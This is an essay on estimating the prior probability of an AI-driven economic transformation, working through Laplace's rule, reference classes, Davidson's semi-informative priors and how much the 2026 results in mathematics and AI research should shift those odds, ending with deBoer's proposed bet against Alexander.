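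To measure progress, Alexander starts with world output, which rose from about $40 trillion to $120 trillion a year during deBoer's life. Two thirds of today's output has therefore been added since deBoer was born. But raising a harvest from 10 bushels to 100 matters more than raising it from 10,000 to 10,100, so Alexander prefers a logarithmic scale, which counts every doubling equally. On that scale, he puts about 20% of all progress within deBoer's lifetime. Because deBoer had objected that progress slowed after about 1970, Alexander also looks at productivity, and estimates 15% by eye from a chart. He uses that figure as the chance that the greatest advance so far would fall within deBoer's lifetime. Changes on the scale of farming or industry have happened twice, so he doubles the chance to 30%.

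The 20% figure covers only part of history. Output tripled, and on a logarithmic scale a tripling is a fifth of total growth only if output has grown 243-fold (3<sup>5</sup>). In Roodman's series, output has grown that much since the sixteenth century. Since 10,000 BC, it has grown about 54,000-fold, which makes a tripling 10% of the total. Alexander's preferred 15% has a similar problem, since no productivity series reaches back to the beginning of farming.

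A more basic difficulty is that Alexander's method locates the greatest advance of the past. We already know that farming and industry both came before deBoer was born. A forecast needs two other numbers, the rate at which transformations have come and the amount of history still ahead. If they come independently at a steady rate, then

chance of at least one = 1 − e<sup>−expected number</sup>

The table applies this to the next hundred years. It uses a round figure of 100 billion people born so far and assumes births continue at about 130 million a year.

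| Two transformations in | Amount in the next 100 years | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 centuries of human existence | 1 century | 0.08% |
| 120 centuries since farming began | 1 century | 1.7% |
| 100 billion births | 13 billion | 23% |
| 15.7 doublings of world output since 10,000 BC | 1.44 doublings, if growth is 1% a year | 17% |
| 15.7 doublings of world output since 10,000 BC | 4.26 doublings, if growth is 3% a year | 42% |

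Counting by progress gives a range that includes Alexander's 30%, although his own calculation doesn't establish that figure. DeBoer's point about slower growth is also somewhat persuasive, since the chance falls from 42% to 17% if growth drops to 1%. But it doesn't justify his original number, because even since 1973 world output has grown about twenty times as fast as it did between 1000 and 1500.

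Counting by progress is partly circular, however. Nearly seven of the 15.7 doublings came after 1820, as a result of industrialization. The method counts them as reasons to expect another transformation, so each transformation makes the next one look more likely simply by raising output. A richer world with more researchers plausibly produces more inventions, but it is less likely to produce more lasting jumps in the growth rate, since the doublings after 1820 brought no such jump even though electricity and computers spread during them.

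### Are we living at the most influential time?

MacAskill (2020) makes a more careful argument for a very low prior in *Are we living at the hinge of history?* He examines the claim that people alive today are among the most influential who will ever live, in a civilization that eventually spreads to the stars. He calls a time influential if a person can do an unusual amount of good then, on average, by spending resources directly instead of investing them for later.

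His prior comes from the *self-sampling assumption*, that we should reason as if we were picked at random from everyone who ever lives. If there are *n* people, the chance of being among the top *m* in any respect is *m*/*n*. Before we know anything else about a Scot, the chance that they are one of the hundred funniest people in Scotland is 100 in 5.4 million. If 100 trillion people are still to come, the chance of being among the million most influential is 1 in 100 million. If humanity settles even 0.1% of the galaxy's stars, that chance is about 1 in a million trillion.

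MacAskill adds that the claim is "fishy" as well as improbable. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards is very improbable, but only a suspiciously neat one should make us doubt that anyone shuffled it. Similarly, people who conclude that they live at the pivot of history should suspect their own reasoning. MacAskill quotes Li Si, an adviser in ancient China, who urged the ruler of Qin to conquer his rivals because this was "the one moment in 10,000 ages". Li Si's claim comes from a period of very slow growth, which ITIF's collection of such claims did not cover, but it was about a political opportunity and not a new technology. It was also partly right, since Qin went on to unify China.

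In *The hinge of history hypothesis*, Mogensen (2022) objects that many people who call this time pivotal do so because they fear that humanity may soon die out, whereas MacAskill's version of the claim assumes that it won't. Without that assumption, the prior has to be an average over long and short futures. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion is the last. If it is, the million most influential people make up 1 in 7,700 of everyone now alive or yet to be born. Multiplying by 10% gives a prior of at least 1 in 77,000, since the longer futures can only add to it. That is at least 12 trillion times as high as one in a million trillion.

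Mogensen warns against averaging the possible sizes of the future population and then dividing by that average. The correct method is to divide by each possible size first and then average the results. The order matters because one enormous possible future dominates the average size but adds almost nothing to the average chance.

Mogensen's correction is right, but the higher figure comes almost entirely from futures in which humanity soon ends. MacAskill had already narrowed his claim in a March 2020 correction to *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, the 2019 post that preceded his paper. There he asks only whether it is true both that this is the most influential century and that an enormous future lies ahead. His prior for that combination remains very low.

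This prior is still the wrong one for an AI transformation. The Industrial Revolution permanently raised the growth rate, whether or not people in 1800 were the most influential who will ever live. AI could do the same without making the present the most influential time ever. MacAskill also considers today's rapid growth the strongest argument against his view. He accepts that if there is a 10% chance that the most influential time comes during a period of unusually fast growth, there is at least a 10% chance that we live in the most influential 10,000 years. One fact about the present can therefore overcome most of an astronomically low prior, though it doesn't distinguish this century from the next few thousand years.

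Ord objects to spreading the probability evenly across centuries. Some events, such as extinction, can happen only once. If each century has some chance of bringing such an event, the event is more likely to happen in an early century than in a late one. He therefore prefers a prior that declines over time, based on a rule by the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace.

### What would Laplace's rule have predicted in 1700?

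Laplace wanted to know how confident a person who had seen the sun rise every day, and knew nothing else about the universe, should be that it would rise tomorrow. If an event has happened in *s* out of *n* trials, his rule gives the chance that it will happen in the next one as

(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

The reasoning, applied to centuries without a transformation, is as follows.

1. Each century has the same unknown chance, *p*, of bringing a transformation. Before any evidence, every value of *p* from 0 to 1 is equally likely, so the average is one half.
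2. A century without a transformation counts against high values of *p*. After *n* such centuries, the weight on each value is proportional to (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.
3. The average of *p* under those weights is 1/(*n* + 2).

The result is the same as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record.

Someone in 1700 who counted from the year 500 would have seen twelve centuries without a transformation, and the rule would have given a 1/14 chance, or 7%, of one in the next century. For someone who counted from 10,000 BC, just after farming began, there would have been 117 such centuries and the chance would have been 1/119, or 0.8%. The Industrial Revolution began within a hundred years, so the first person's method seems to have been better.

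But that person would have raised many false alarms, giving a 50% chance of a transformation in the sixth century, 33% in the seventh and 25% in the eighth. A fairer test compares the probability each method gave to the whole record of twelve centuries without a transformation followed by one with a transformation. The last row of the table shows the result of counting by progress, as Alexander does, using Roodman's output figures and treating farming as one earlier success.

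| Method | Chance of a transformation in the century after 1700 | Probability of the whole sequence from 500 |
|---|---|---|
| DeBoer's constant rate | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| A constant 1% a century | 1% | 0.9% |
| Laplace's rule, counting from 10,000 BC | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Laplace's rule, counting from 500 | 7% | 0.5% |
| One transformation per doublings of output so far | about 5% | about 4% |

DeBoer's rate does at least sixteen times worse than any other method. Counting by progress does best, partly because it counts farming as an extra success. If Laplace's rule did too, the figures for 10,000 BC would be 1.7% and 1.4%. A single event isn't enough to rank the remaining methods, and this period makes low rates look bad because it ends with a transformation. Over the previous 200,000 years, deBoer's rate would have done very well.

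Ord uses a variant of the rule that adds half an imaginary success, which gives 1/(2*n* + 2) when the event has never happened. With 2,000 centuries of human history, the chance for the next century is about 1 in 4,000. But he thinks we should measure history in human lives instead of years. People alive today are roughly a twentieth of everyone who has ever lived, which makes the chance about 1 in 40. In his 2019 post, MacAskill suggested 1 in 100,000 or 1 in a million.

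MacAskill replies that Ord's method would have made it very likely that the most influential people lived in the distant past, and that nobody would set a prior for "funniest person ever" this way. This is a good objection when the prior is for a superlative, because someone must hold it. It has less force against a prior for an event that may never happen, such as a transformation. But a transformation can happen more than once, so Ord's argument that early occurrences rule out later ones doesn't apply to it.

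### Semi-informative priors

Davidson (2021) tries to make such choices less arbitrary in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, the source of the 8% by 2036 estimate that Karnofsky cited. Davidson imagines someone who has been isolated since AI research began in 1956 and has since learned only how much effort went into it and that nobody had yet built AGI. Davidson then asks what probability this person should give to AGI by 2036.

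Laplace's rule gives 20%, based on 64 years of failure by 2020. Davidson rejects this figure because the same rule would have given a 50% chance of success in the first year of research and 91% within ten years. If each trial were a month instead of a year, the chance within ten years would have been 99%. The rule doesn't account for how rarely ambitious projects succeed right away.

He therefore replaces its fixed starting point with four choices: the chance of success in the first trial, how quickly failures should lower it, when to start counting, and what counts as a trial. If the first-year chance is 1/*N* and failures count as in Laplace's rule, then after *n* years of failure the chance for the next year is 1/(*N* + *n*). Davidson's central value for *N* is 300. After 64 years of failure, the chance is 1/364 for the next year and about 4% for the next sixteen years.

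To choose the first-year chance, Davidson compares four reference classes.

- **Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build.** He lists 11 successes, with a median time of 75 years, and takes 1/300 as a cautious estimate. He considers this class the most relevant.
- **Technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020.** If every such project had a high chance, we'd expect an implausible number of breakthroughs each decade, so he sets a limit of about 1/100.
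- **Developments that transformed work and society.** Counting two in history and weighting years by technological progress, he gets a limit of 1/130.
- **Famous mathematical conjectures.** Mathematicians solved about 1 in 170 of the open ones each year. These data were the best of the four but, he thought, the least relevant.

The estimate also depends heavily on the starting date. If people have been trying to automate their work since 5000 BC, and every year counts equally, the chance of AGI by 2036 falls to 0.2%. But progress was far slower in ancient times. When Davidson weights the years before 1956 by population, economic growth or technological progress, they count as 139 to 220 trials instead of nearly 7,000. The chance of AGI by 2036 then rises to about 3% to 5% for first-year chances of 1/300 to 1/100. Weighting by progress removes much of the disagreement between people who start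 counting at different dates.

Measuring trials by researchers' work or computing power instead of years raises the estimates, because both were growing quickly. Davidson's final 8% combines several versions, and he considers anything from 1% to 18% reasonable. One commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, a LessWrong post explaining the method, calls the method "useless" because a "first trial" of building AGI has no clear meaning. That seems too harsh, because although the first-year chance is a judgment, stating it openly lets other people see where they disagree.

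Davidson finds that decades of failure to build AGI barely lower an estimate that was already low. Someone who thought in 1956 that each year had a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing AGI would have lowered that only to 1 in 1,064 by 2020. A very low estimate today therefore has to come mainly from a belief, held before anyone tried, that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years.

### Malthus and the end of a pattern

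Even a long and consistent record can mislead if the conditions behind it change. Thomas Malthus's 1798 forecast had better support than most. He argued that an unchecked population could double every 25 years, while food production could at best rise by a fixed amount in the same period. After 225 years the population would be 512 times as large and the food supply only ten times as large. He concluded that hunger, disease or later marriage had to hold numbers down, and that living standards could not rise for long.

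The record supported him, since output per person had grown very little for many centuries. If we count 118 centuries since 10,000 BC without a lasting escape from poverty, Laplace's rule gives a 99% chance of another century without one. Yet within a few decades, output per person began a rise that continues today. Roodman's accelerating curve, fitted to data up to 1700, also predicted too little growth by 1820.

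Malthus's pattern depended on extra output leading to enough population growth to use it up. That link weakened after 1820 and later broke in the richest countries. To foresee this, Malthus would have had to ask what the pattern depended on and whether that was changing, because counting past centuries could not have revealed it.

The same question applies to the steady 2% growth of the United States. That record comes entirely from a period when only people could do most mental work, so it is much weaker evidence about an economy without that limit.

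Malthus is a selected example, like the famous failed predictions, and nobody has counted the well-supported patterns that continued for another two centuries. His case shows that a pattern with a long record can fail, but not how often this happens.

### The reference class problem

All these calculations face what philosophers call the *reference class problem*. Any case belongs to many classes, and each may give a different frequency. Suppose an insurer wants to estimate the chance that a 50-year-old man will live to 80. He smokes, runs marathons and has long-lived parents. The figures for smokers, for runners and for the sons of long-lived parents will all differ, and there may be no figures for men who are all three.

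The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest reference class that has reliable statistics. For AI, narrowness and reliable statistics conflict. "New technologies" is a class with thousands of members, but most of them, such as better zippers, tell us little about AI. "Changes that allowed the economy to make more of its own workers" would be highly relevant, but arguably has no members.

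In a 2007 paper, Alan Hájek argued that the reference class problem affects every theory of probability, including those that treat probabilities as degrees of belief. On his view, a probability is always relative to some class or condition, so a single event has no one true probability. We still have to decide which of its many conditional probabilities should guide us. More data won't necessarily help. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that statistical methods can reduce the problem when someone makes predictions about many individuals at once, but cannot solve it for one individual. An insurer with a million customers can check which classes predict best, but forecasters of AI can't do this because they have only one case.

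Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated this at length online in 2008. Hanson treated AI as a possible next growth mode in his series and estimated its speed from the earlier ones. Yudkowsky replied that the outside view works for tasks much like earlier ones, such as finishing another student essay, and that a machine able to improve its own intelligence is too different from farms and factories for the outside view to apply. He preferred to reason about causes, even if that gave only rough conclusions.

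Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, reports in *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021) that Yudkowsky would reserve the term "reference class" for large samples of very similar cases. Hanson's series has two transitions, so it clearly fails that standard. A commenter on the post agrees that calling Hanson's model an outside view makes the reasoning sound stronger than it is. But Yudkowsky's standard would leave no base rate for AI, and people who reason about causes still have to start from some prior.

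Kokotajlo proposes dropping the terms "outside view" and "inside view". He noticed people using "outside view" for extrapolating trends, deferring to experts, correcting for bias and distrusting ideas that sound like science fiction. He guesses that only about a fifth of uses involve a reference class. He worries that all of them gain credibility from the success of Kahneman's method on cases like the textbook. One reviewer of the post replies that the broad distinction is still useful and that people should just specify what they mean.

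Kokotajlo's distinctions clarify this dispute, whether or not people give up the terms. Hanson argues by analogy from a few large changes. Roodman extrapolates a trend. Davidson does use reference classes, although some of them are small. DeBoer's principle uses no reference class. It divides one span of time by another and assumes that all centuries are alike, without counting how often anything happened. So it isn't an outside view in Kahneman's sense, although it reaches the kind of skeptical conclusion people associate with one.

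### Which classes can be defended?

One defensible reference class is general-purpose technologies. None of the five that Charles Jones considers, from electricity to the internet, caused a lasting jump in American growth. Laplace's rule therefore gives the next one a 1/7 chance, or 14%, of causing such a jump. Adding steam as a success raises the chance to 2/8, or 25%, while using a list of thirty technologies with no successes gives 3%. This class suits someone who thinks AI resembles electricity, but it is of little use to someone who thinks AI can replace workers in general, since none of these technologies could.

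The other defensible class is past transformations. It has only two clear members, but they are the right kind of event. Averaging them over all of human existence is hard to justify because both came so late. Averaging them over the years since farming began gives about a 2% chance of another in the next century. This is probably too low, since it makes a transformation no more likely now than in 8000 BC, when there were only a few million people and no writing or science. Counting by births or by progress instead of years gives 17% to 42%. The top of that range depends on growth staying at 3% and on growth itself bringing transformations, which nothing since 1820 has confirmed.

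A prior between 2% and 40% for the next hundred years is therefore reasonable. Between 10% and 20% seems a fair compromise, though that range isn't derived from a calculation. These figures cover a transformation from any cause, so the prior for one caused by AI must be somewhat lower. Even 2% is about sixty times deBoer's 0.03%. Someone who starts from one of these priors should doubt the prediction but has no grounds for treating it as absurd.

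The base rate is much lower for predictions with early dates. If the yearly chance is constant, 2% to 40% over a century becomes about 0.3% to 7% by 2040. The AI experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey gave a 35% chance that by then AI would rank with agriculture or the rise of humans. Even the top of the base-rate range is far below 35%, so most of their confidence has to come from evidence about AI itself.

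## How much evidence does it take to outweigh the base rate?

Bayes' rule shows how strong evidence must be to justify moving from a base rate to a forecast like the experts'. It is easiest to use with odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false.

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

A prior of 7%, for example, is odds of 7 to 93, or about 0.075. Evidence that is ten times as probable with a transformation as without one has a likelihood ratio of 10, so it multiplies the odds by 10, to 0.75. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives the probability, 0.75/1.75, or 43%.

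The table applies the rule to deBoer's prior, Alexander's prior, and a prior of 7%, the share of all people ever born who are alive now.

| Prior | After a ratio of 10 | After a ratio of 100 | After a ratio of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.033% | 0.3% | 3% | 25% |
| 7% | 43% | 88% | 99% |
| 30% | 81% | 98% | 99.8% |

Evidence of 100 to 1 in favor of an AI transformation would leave someone with deBoer's prior at 3% and someone with Alexander's almost certain. Alexander's prior, the highest, gives odds about 1,300 times those of deBoer's, the lowest, so choosing Alexander's way of counting over deBoer's has the same effect as finding evidence of 1,300 to 1. Two people who agree about everything AI has done so far can therefore still disagree almost completely about whether a transformation is coming.

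More defensible priors require much less evidence. Starting from 15%, a likelihood ratio of 10 raises the probability to 64%. Forecasts with early dates require more. The base rate for a transformation by 2040 is between 0.3% and 7%, and reaching the AI experts' 35% would take a likelihood ratio of about 7 from the top of that range and about 190 from the bottom.

A single observation can outweigh even a very low prior. If a stranger introduces herself as Beatrice Okonjo-Lindqvist, we believe her, even though perhaps one person in a hundred million has that name. People rarely lie about their names, and a liar would almost never pick that one, so the likelihood ratio is enormous. DeBoer is right that someone with his prior should ask for extraordinary evidence, but such evidence is possible. Five years of world economic growth at 15% a year would probably be enough.

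### Claims and measurements

A confident announcement that the world is about to change has a likelihood ratio close to 1. Suppose, with invented numbers, that somebody prominent makes one in 95% of the decades before a transformation and in 90% of other decades. The ratio is 95/90, or about 1.06, which raises a prior of 7% to 7.4%. Ten more announcements add very little if the people making them have read one another's work.

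A measured result can be much stronger evidence of a transformation if such results are rare in periods without one. When Herbert Simon predicted in 1965 that machines would do any human job within twenty years, he could point to programs that played checkers and proved elementary theorems. Unlike Simon, someone who makes the same prediction today can point to a machine that can solve problems on which specialists had spent decades.

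But numbers alone don't make evidence strong. The Triple Revolution memorandum of 1964 cited real figures showing fast growth in output per hour, but such growth often follows a recession, so the figures were about as likely without a revolution as with one. Novelty isn't enough either. Fermi's chain reaction in 1942 had no precedent, but it led to a useful industry and not to a new rate of economic growth.

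Surprise can mislead in the same way. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did. But if the chance was 2% in a world without a transformation and 4% in a world with one, the result has a likelihood ratio of only 2. To weigh a result, we have to compare how likely it would be if AI brought a transformation with how likely it would be if AI turned out like electricity.

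### Open problems in mathematics

The most striking results of 2026 are in mathematics. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 were solved in six months. That is more than from 1992 to 2025 combined, and the previous record for a single year was four. djbinder considers the wave of solutions to have "no precedent in the history of science". On November 20, Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's internal models.

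For these results, unlike the famous failed predictions, we know the total number of attempts. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) examines the hundreds of papers that OpenAI released in October. The company had given its model about 4,000 open problems, and the model solved or made progress on 372 (9%). Of those results, 63% are full solutions and 27% are solutions of special cases. Only 21% are counterexamples, so the model was mostly doing more than searching for exceptions. Each result took very roughly $100 to $1,000 of computing.

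AI could succeed at mathematics without bringing about a transformation, because mathematics suits it unusually well. A computer can check a proof, so a system can make thousands of attempts and discard the failures, which a nurse or a sales manager can't do. Machines have also outclassed the best human players at chess since 1997 and at Go since 2016, and economic growth hasn't changed. djbinder considers Go the closest parallel, but points out that mathematics accumulates, since other people can build on a theorem once it is proved.

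In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson writes that he knows of no direct practical implications of the new theorems in OpenAI's October results, though he has no doubt that mathematicians who understood the ideas would eventually find some. So it is easy to imagine AI being superhuman at proofs but merely useful at most other work.

The size of the ratio depends on why someone doubts a transformation. A Substack post, *People are now making wagers on when the Singularity will kick off*, places deBoer among those who think AI is "just a glorified stochastic parrot", a program that recombines text it has already seen. Such a program would be very unlikely to prove the Riemann hypothesis, so the mathematical results count heavily against that view. They count much less against the view of an economist such as Charles Jones, who already expects AI to become extremely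 capable but thinks the remaining human tasks will hold growth back. The results mostly move probability from the first kind of skepticism to the second, and only some of it from skepticism to belief in a transformation.

### AI that does AI research

Results about AI research bear more directly on growth, because the main theoretical reason to expect growth to accelerate is that AI could produce new ideas, including ideas for better AI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates how often its agents complete research tasks without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The estimated rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but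 only 25% for writing code to serve models to users.

Even when rates double in seven months, a research group that hands over half its short tasks does not get twice as much done if the other half holds it up. In September, OpenAI wrote in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* that its overall progress probably wouldn't keep pace with such measures, because research has many potential bottlenecks. People still chose the priorities and judged which results to pursue.

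A measure of the whole process would be better evidence, and the evaluation group METR spent three months inside Anthropic trying to get one. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic was progressing on well-scoped tasks twice as fast as a year earlier, and that most of the increase was probably due to its use of AI. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says much of that evidence "had multiple plausible interpretations".

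*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, on LessWrong, offers one such interpretation. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests, OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced models trained to reason at length before answering. Anthropic's models sped up similarly in late 2025. AI agents were too weak in 2024 to have caused OpenAI's speedup, so Anthropic's may also have come from reasoning training. On this account, each company's models sped up once and then improved at a steady rate. If AI were speeding up its own development, we'd expect the rate to keep rising.

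Even so, no earlier technology did a substantial share of the research needed to improve it. A world headed for an AI transformation would almost certainly pass through a stage like this one, though a world in which computing power and human judgment continue to limit AI research might well do so too. If we guess that the chance is 90% in the first world and 30% in the second, the likelihood ratio is 3.

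### A sudden fall in pretraining loss

A company first trains a language model to predict text, and then to answer questions or write programs. *Pretraining loss* measures how badly the model predicts text it hasn't seen. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), the METR researchers Ajeya Cotra, Jean-Stanislas Denain and Tom Cunningham analyze figures that OpenAI published for 13 of its models since 2022, all tested on the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterward, roughly seven times as fast. The usual formulas relating loss to computing power would have suggested a slowdown.

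In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw offers a fairly ordinary explanation. gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and that when it fixed the problem around March 2026, two years of accumulated research took effect at once and the company had spare computing power to use. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but calls it the "null hypothesis to beat". If this is right, improvement was unusually slow before 2026 and has partly been catching up since. Averaged over the four years, the fall is roughly 0.05 a year, which is about twice the earlier rate instead of seven times.

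Loss also leaves out much of what makes models useful. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Two broader indexes of capability show no break in trend like the one in OpenAI's loss, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish report on a METR research note. The researchers tentatively attribute this mismatch to differences in how much models gain from writing longer answers.

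Nine months of rapid improvement at one company with a backlog of ideas is quite likely even without a transformation, so this is the weakest of the results. It would become much stronger if the loss kept falling at the new rate for another two years, by which time the backlog should be used up.

### Why the ratios cannot be multiplied

We can give each of these findings a ratio and multiply the ratios only if the findings are independent, meaning that one would not make another more likely once we know whether a transformation is coming. The findings from 2026 clearly aren't independent. gw guesses that the model behind one of the year's best-known proofs shared its pretraining with GPT-6.2 Astra, a recent OpenAI model. If so, the proof and the latest fall in loss are partly two measurements of the same system. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* similarly finds an acceleration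 in three of four measures of capability, apparently driven in all three by reasoning models.

Suppose AI becomes very good at problems with checkable answers, and this one development accounts for three separate findings.

1. The development has an 80% chance of happening if a transformation is coming and a 16% chance if not, a ratio of 5.
2. If it happens, each finding has a 90% chance of appearing, whether or not a transformation is coming. If it doesn't happen, each has a 5% chance.
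3. Any one finding then has a 73% chance of appearing with a transformation and an 18.6% chance without one, a ratio of 3.9.
4. Multiplying three ratios of 3.9 gives about 60, which would raise a prior of 7% to 82%.
5. The true ratio for the three findings together is 5, which raises it to 27%.

After one finding, we can be fairly sure that the development has happened. The other findings make us surer of that, but they add no further evidence about whether it leads to a transformation, and nor would a hundred more solved problems. We would learn more from a different kind of result, such as robots that learn unfamiliar physical jobs or a company whose output per worker keeps doubling.

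The calculation should also include evidence against a transformation. American productivity is growing at an ordinary rate, which is more likely if no transformation is coming. The likelihood ratio is only a little below 1, because even people who expect a transformation expect its economic effects to lag behind the technology. People who chose a high prior because technology is advancing quickly should also not count the same advances again as new evidence.

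No one can calculate the combined ratio for 2026 from data, but 3 to 10 seems reasonable, since the results in mathematics and AI research would be surprising but quite believable in a world where AI ends up like electricity. A ratio in that range would raise a prior of 15% to between 35% and 64%, and deBoer's 0.033% to 0.3% at most.

### Patel and Erdil

Dwarkesh Patel says these results changed his mind. Earlier in 2026 he would have put superintelligence at least "the better part of a decade" away. By November 13 he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. He doesn't give percentages, but going from a 10% chance to a 60% chance would mean giving the new evidence a likelihood ratio of about 13.

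Mathematics was an important reason for the change. Patel accepts Toby Ord's observation that there is very little evidence of AI asking powerful questions or opening up new fields of mathematics. He replies that AI solved one of the million-dollar Millennium Prize problems without those abilities, and that AI research needs them even less. Mathematicians want to understand why something is true, whereas a company training a model mainly wants to know whether a new method works, which it can find out by measuring the result. Patel thinks much of the progress in AI has come from combining existing ideas. His friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, argues that people could have invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, two years earlier.

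That analogy is persuasive about generating ideas but weaker about testing them. Checking a proof often takes little computing power, but finding out whether a training method works on a large model can take a great deal. If computing power is what limits progress, a thousand times as many ideas may speed it up only somewhat.

Ege Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, has doubts of this kind. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he and Daniel Kokotajlo disagree mainly about a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems keep finding better ways to use a fixed stock of computers and a roughly fixed amount of data. Each improvement would help find the next, so that perhaps ten years of progress would happen in six months. Erdil thinks there is too little evidence for this and gives it a 10% to 20% chance over the next three years, while Kokotajlo puts it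 above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu gave even odds to explosive growth this century, so Erdil is hardly a skeptic about transformation. A median of 2040 also implies a much higher chance of a transformation by then than base rates alone suggest, though full automation and faster growth are not quite the same event. A likelihood ratio of between 4 and 9 separates his 10% to 20% from an even chance, far less than the 1,300 that separates deBoer from Alexander. Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed that their probabilities weren't hugely different.

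People who use AI at work often report less dramatic effects. One reader told Patel that he used AI all day and that "this is not what I am seeing at all". Patel replied in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that he had long argued that current models are less productive because they lack basic learning abilities. He called it naive to expect a system like GPT-6 to automate all office work. His prediction depends on what AI can do for AI research, so the reader's experience is only weak evidence against it.

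### DeBoer's wager

In February 2026 deBoer offered to bet Alexander $5,000 that the American economy would stay basically "normal" for three years. Kling's *AI and the Economy* quotes him as saying he chose economic statistics because they are measurable, while terms such as AGI "let people move the goalposts endlessly". Manifold's *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?* lists his 17 conditions, all of which must hold on February 14, 2029 for deBoer to win.

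Manifold is a forecasting site where people trade with play money. The table lists some of the conditions and the probability Manifold traders have assigned to each separately.

| Condition for deBoer to win | Forecast that it holds |
|---|---|
| No occupational category in the official statistics loses half its jobs | 71% |
| Productivity grows by no more than 8% in any year and 20% over three years | 78% |
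| Employment of software developers, accountants, lawyers, consultants and writers falls by no more than 45% | 85% |
| Real GDP ends between 30% lower and 35% higher | 86% |

Unemployment must also be no higher than 18%, and share prices can more than triple or fall by 60% without breaking the terms. Traders gave deBoer a 61% chance of meeting all 17 conditions. Multiplying just the four forecasts in the table gives 40%. The higher figure makes sense if the conditions tend to fail together, since a change large enough to halve the number of jobs in an occupation might also push up productivity.

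TBPN Digest's *Writer Fredrik deBoer bets against AI economic apocalypse* (2026) reports that Alexander "balked", so Manifold's forecast concerns a hypothetical bet on deBoer's original terms. DeBoer wanted to test whether people who predict enormous change really believe it, but refusing the bet doesn't show disbelief. At equal stakes, Alexander should have accepted only if he thought he would probably win. In *My AI Opinions* (June 2026), Alexander gave a 25% chance that AI would be intelligent enough for 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2034. Employers would then need time to use it. Someone with those beliefs can expect a transformation and still expect to lose a bet that ends in early 2029.

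DeBoer's GDP condition allows growth of 10% a year, but growth would probably break his productivity condition first, at a little over 6% a year if working hours stayed level. Growth in Jones and Tonetti's faster simulation passes 6% only by 2030, so deBoer would probably meet his growth conditions even if the economy were headed for explosive growth.

A win for deBoer would thus be weak evidence against a transformation later in the century. Suppose, with invented numbers, that he has an 80% chance of winning if such a transformation is coming and a 95% chance if it isn't. The likelihood ratio would be 80/95, or 0.84, so his win would lower a 15% probability of a transformation to 13%. It would be much stronger evidence against forecasts like that of Kokotajlo, who thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI research will be fully automated in 2027 and that progress will then accelerate.

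On the same numbers, a loss would have a ratio of 4 and raise the probability from 15% to 41%. But that ratio is an average over very different ways of losing. A 35% rise in GDP would be extraordinary evidence, while the collapse of one occupation might mean very little. Traders on Manifold disagree about whether "category" means one of the broad groups in the official statistics or a narrow occupation such as interpreters and translators, which AI could plausibly halve while the rest of the economy continued as before. *zeshen's Shortform* takes deBoer's side on every condition except this one. A war or a pandemic could also violate a condition even if AI played no part.

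A bet between the economist Bryan Caplan and Holden Karnofsky fits the question better. Under the terms in Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Karnofsky wins $5,000 if, in any year up to the end of 2044, gross world product is at least four times or at most half its 2024 level. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000. A fourfold rise in twenty years takes average growth of 7.2% a year, faster than the world economy has ever sustained. Karnofsky believes his side would have lost in every earlier twenty-year period.

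At those stakes, Karnofsky comes out ahead on average if his chance of winning is above one in six. Laplace's rule gives a chance of 1 in 12 after the ten twenty-year periods since 1824, and evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2.2 would raise that to one in six. Counting about 600 such periods since 10,000 BC gives a chance of roughly 1 in 600, and raising that to one in six would take a likelihood ratio of about 120.
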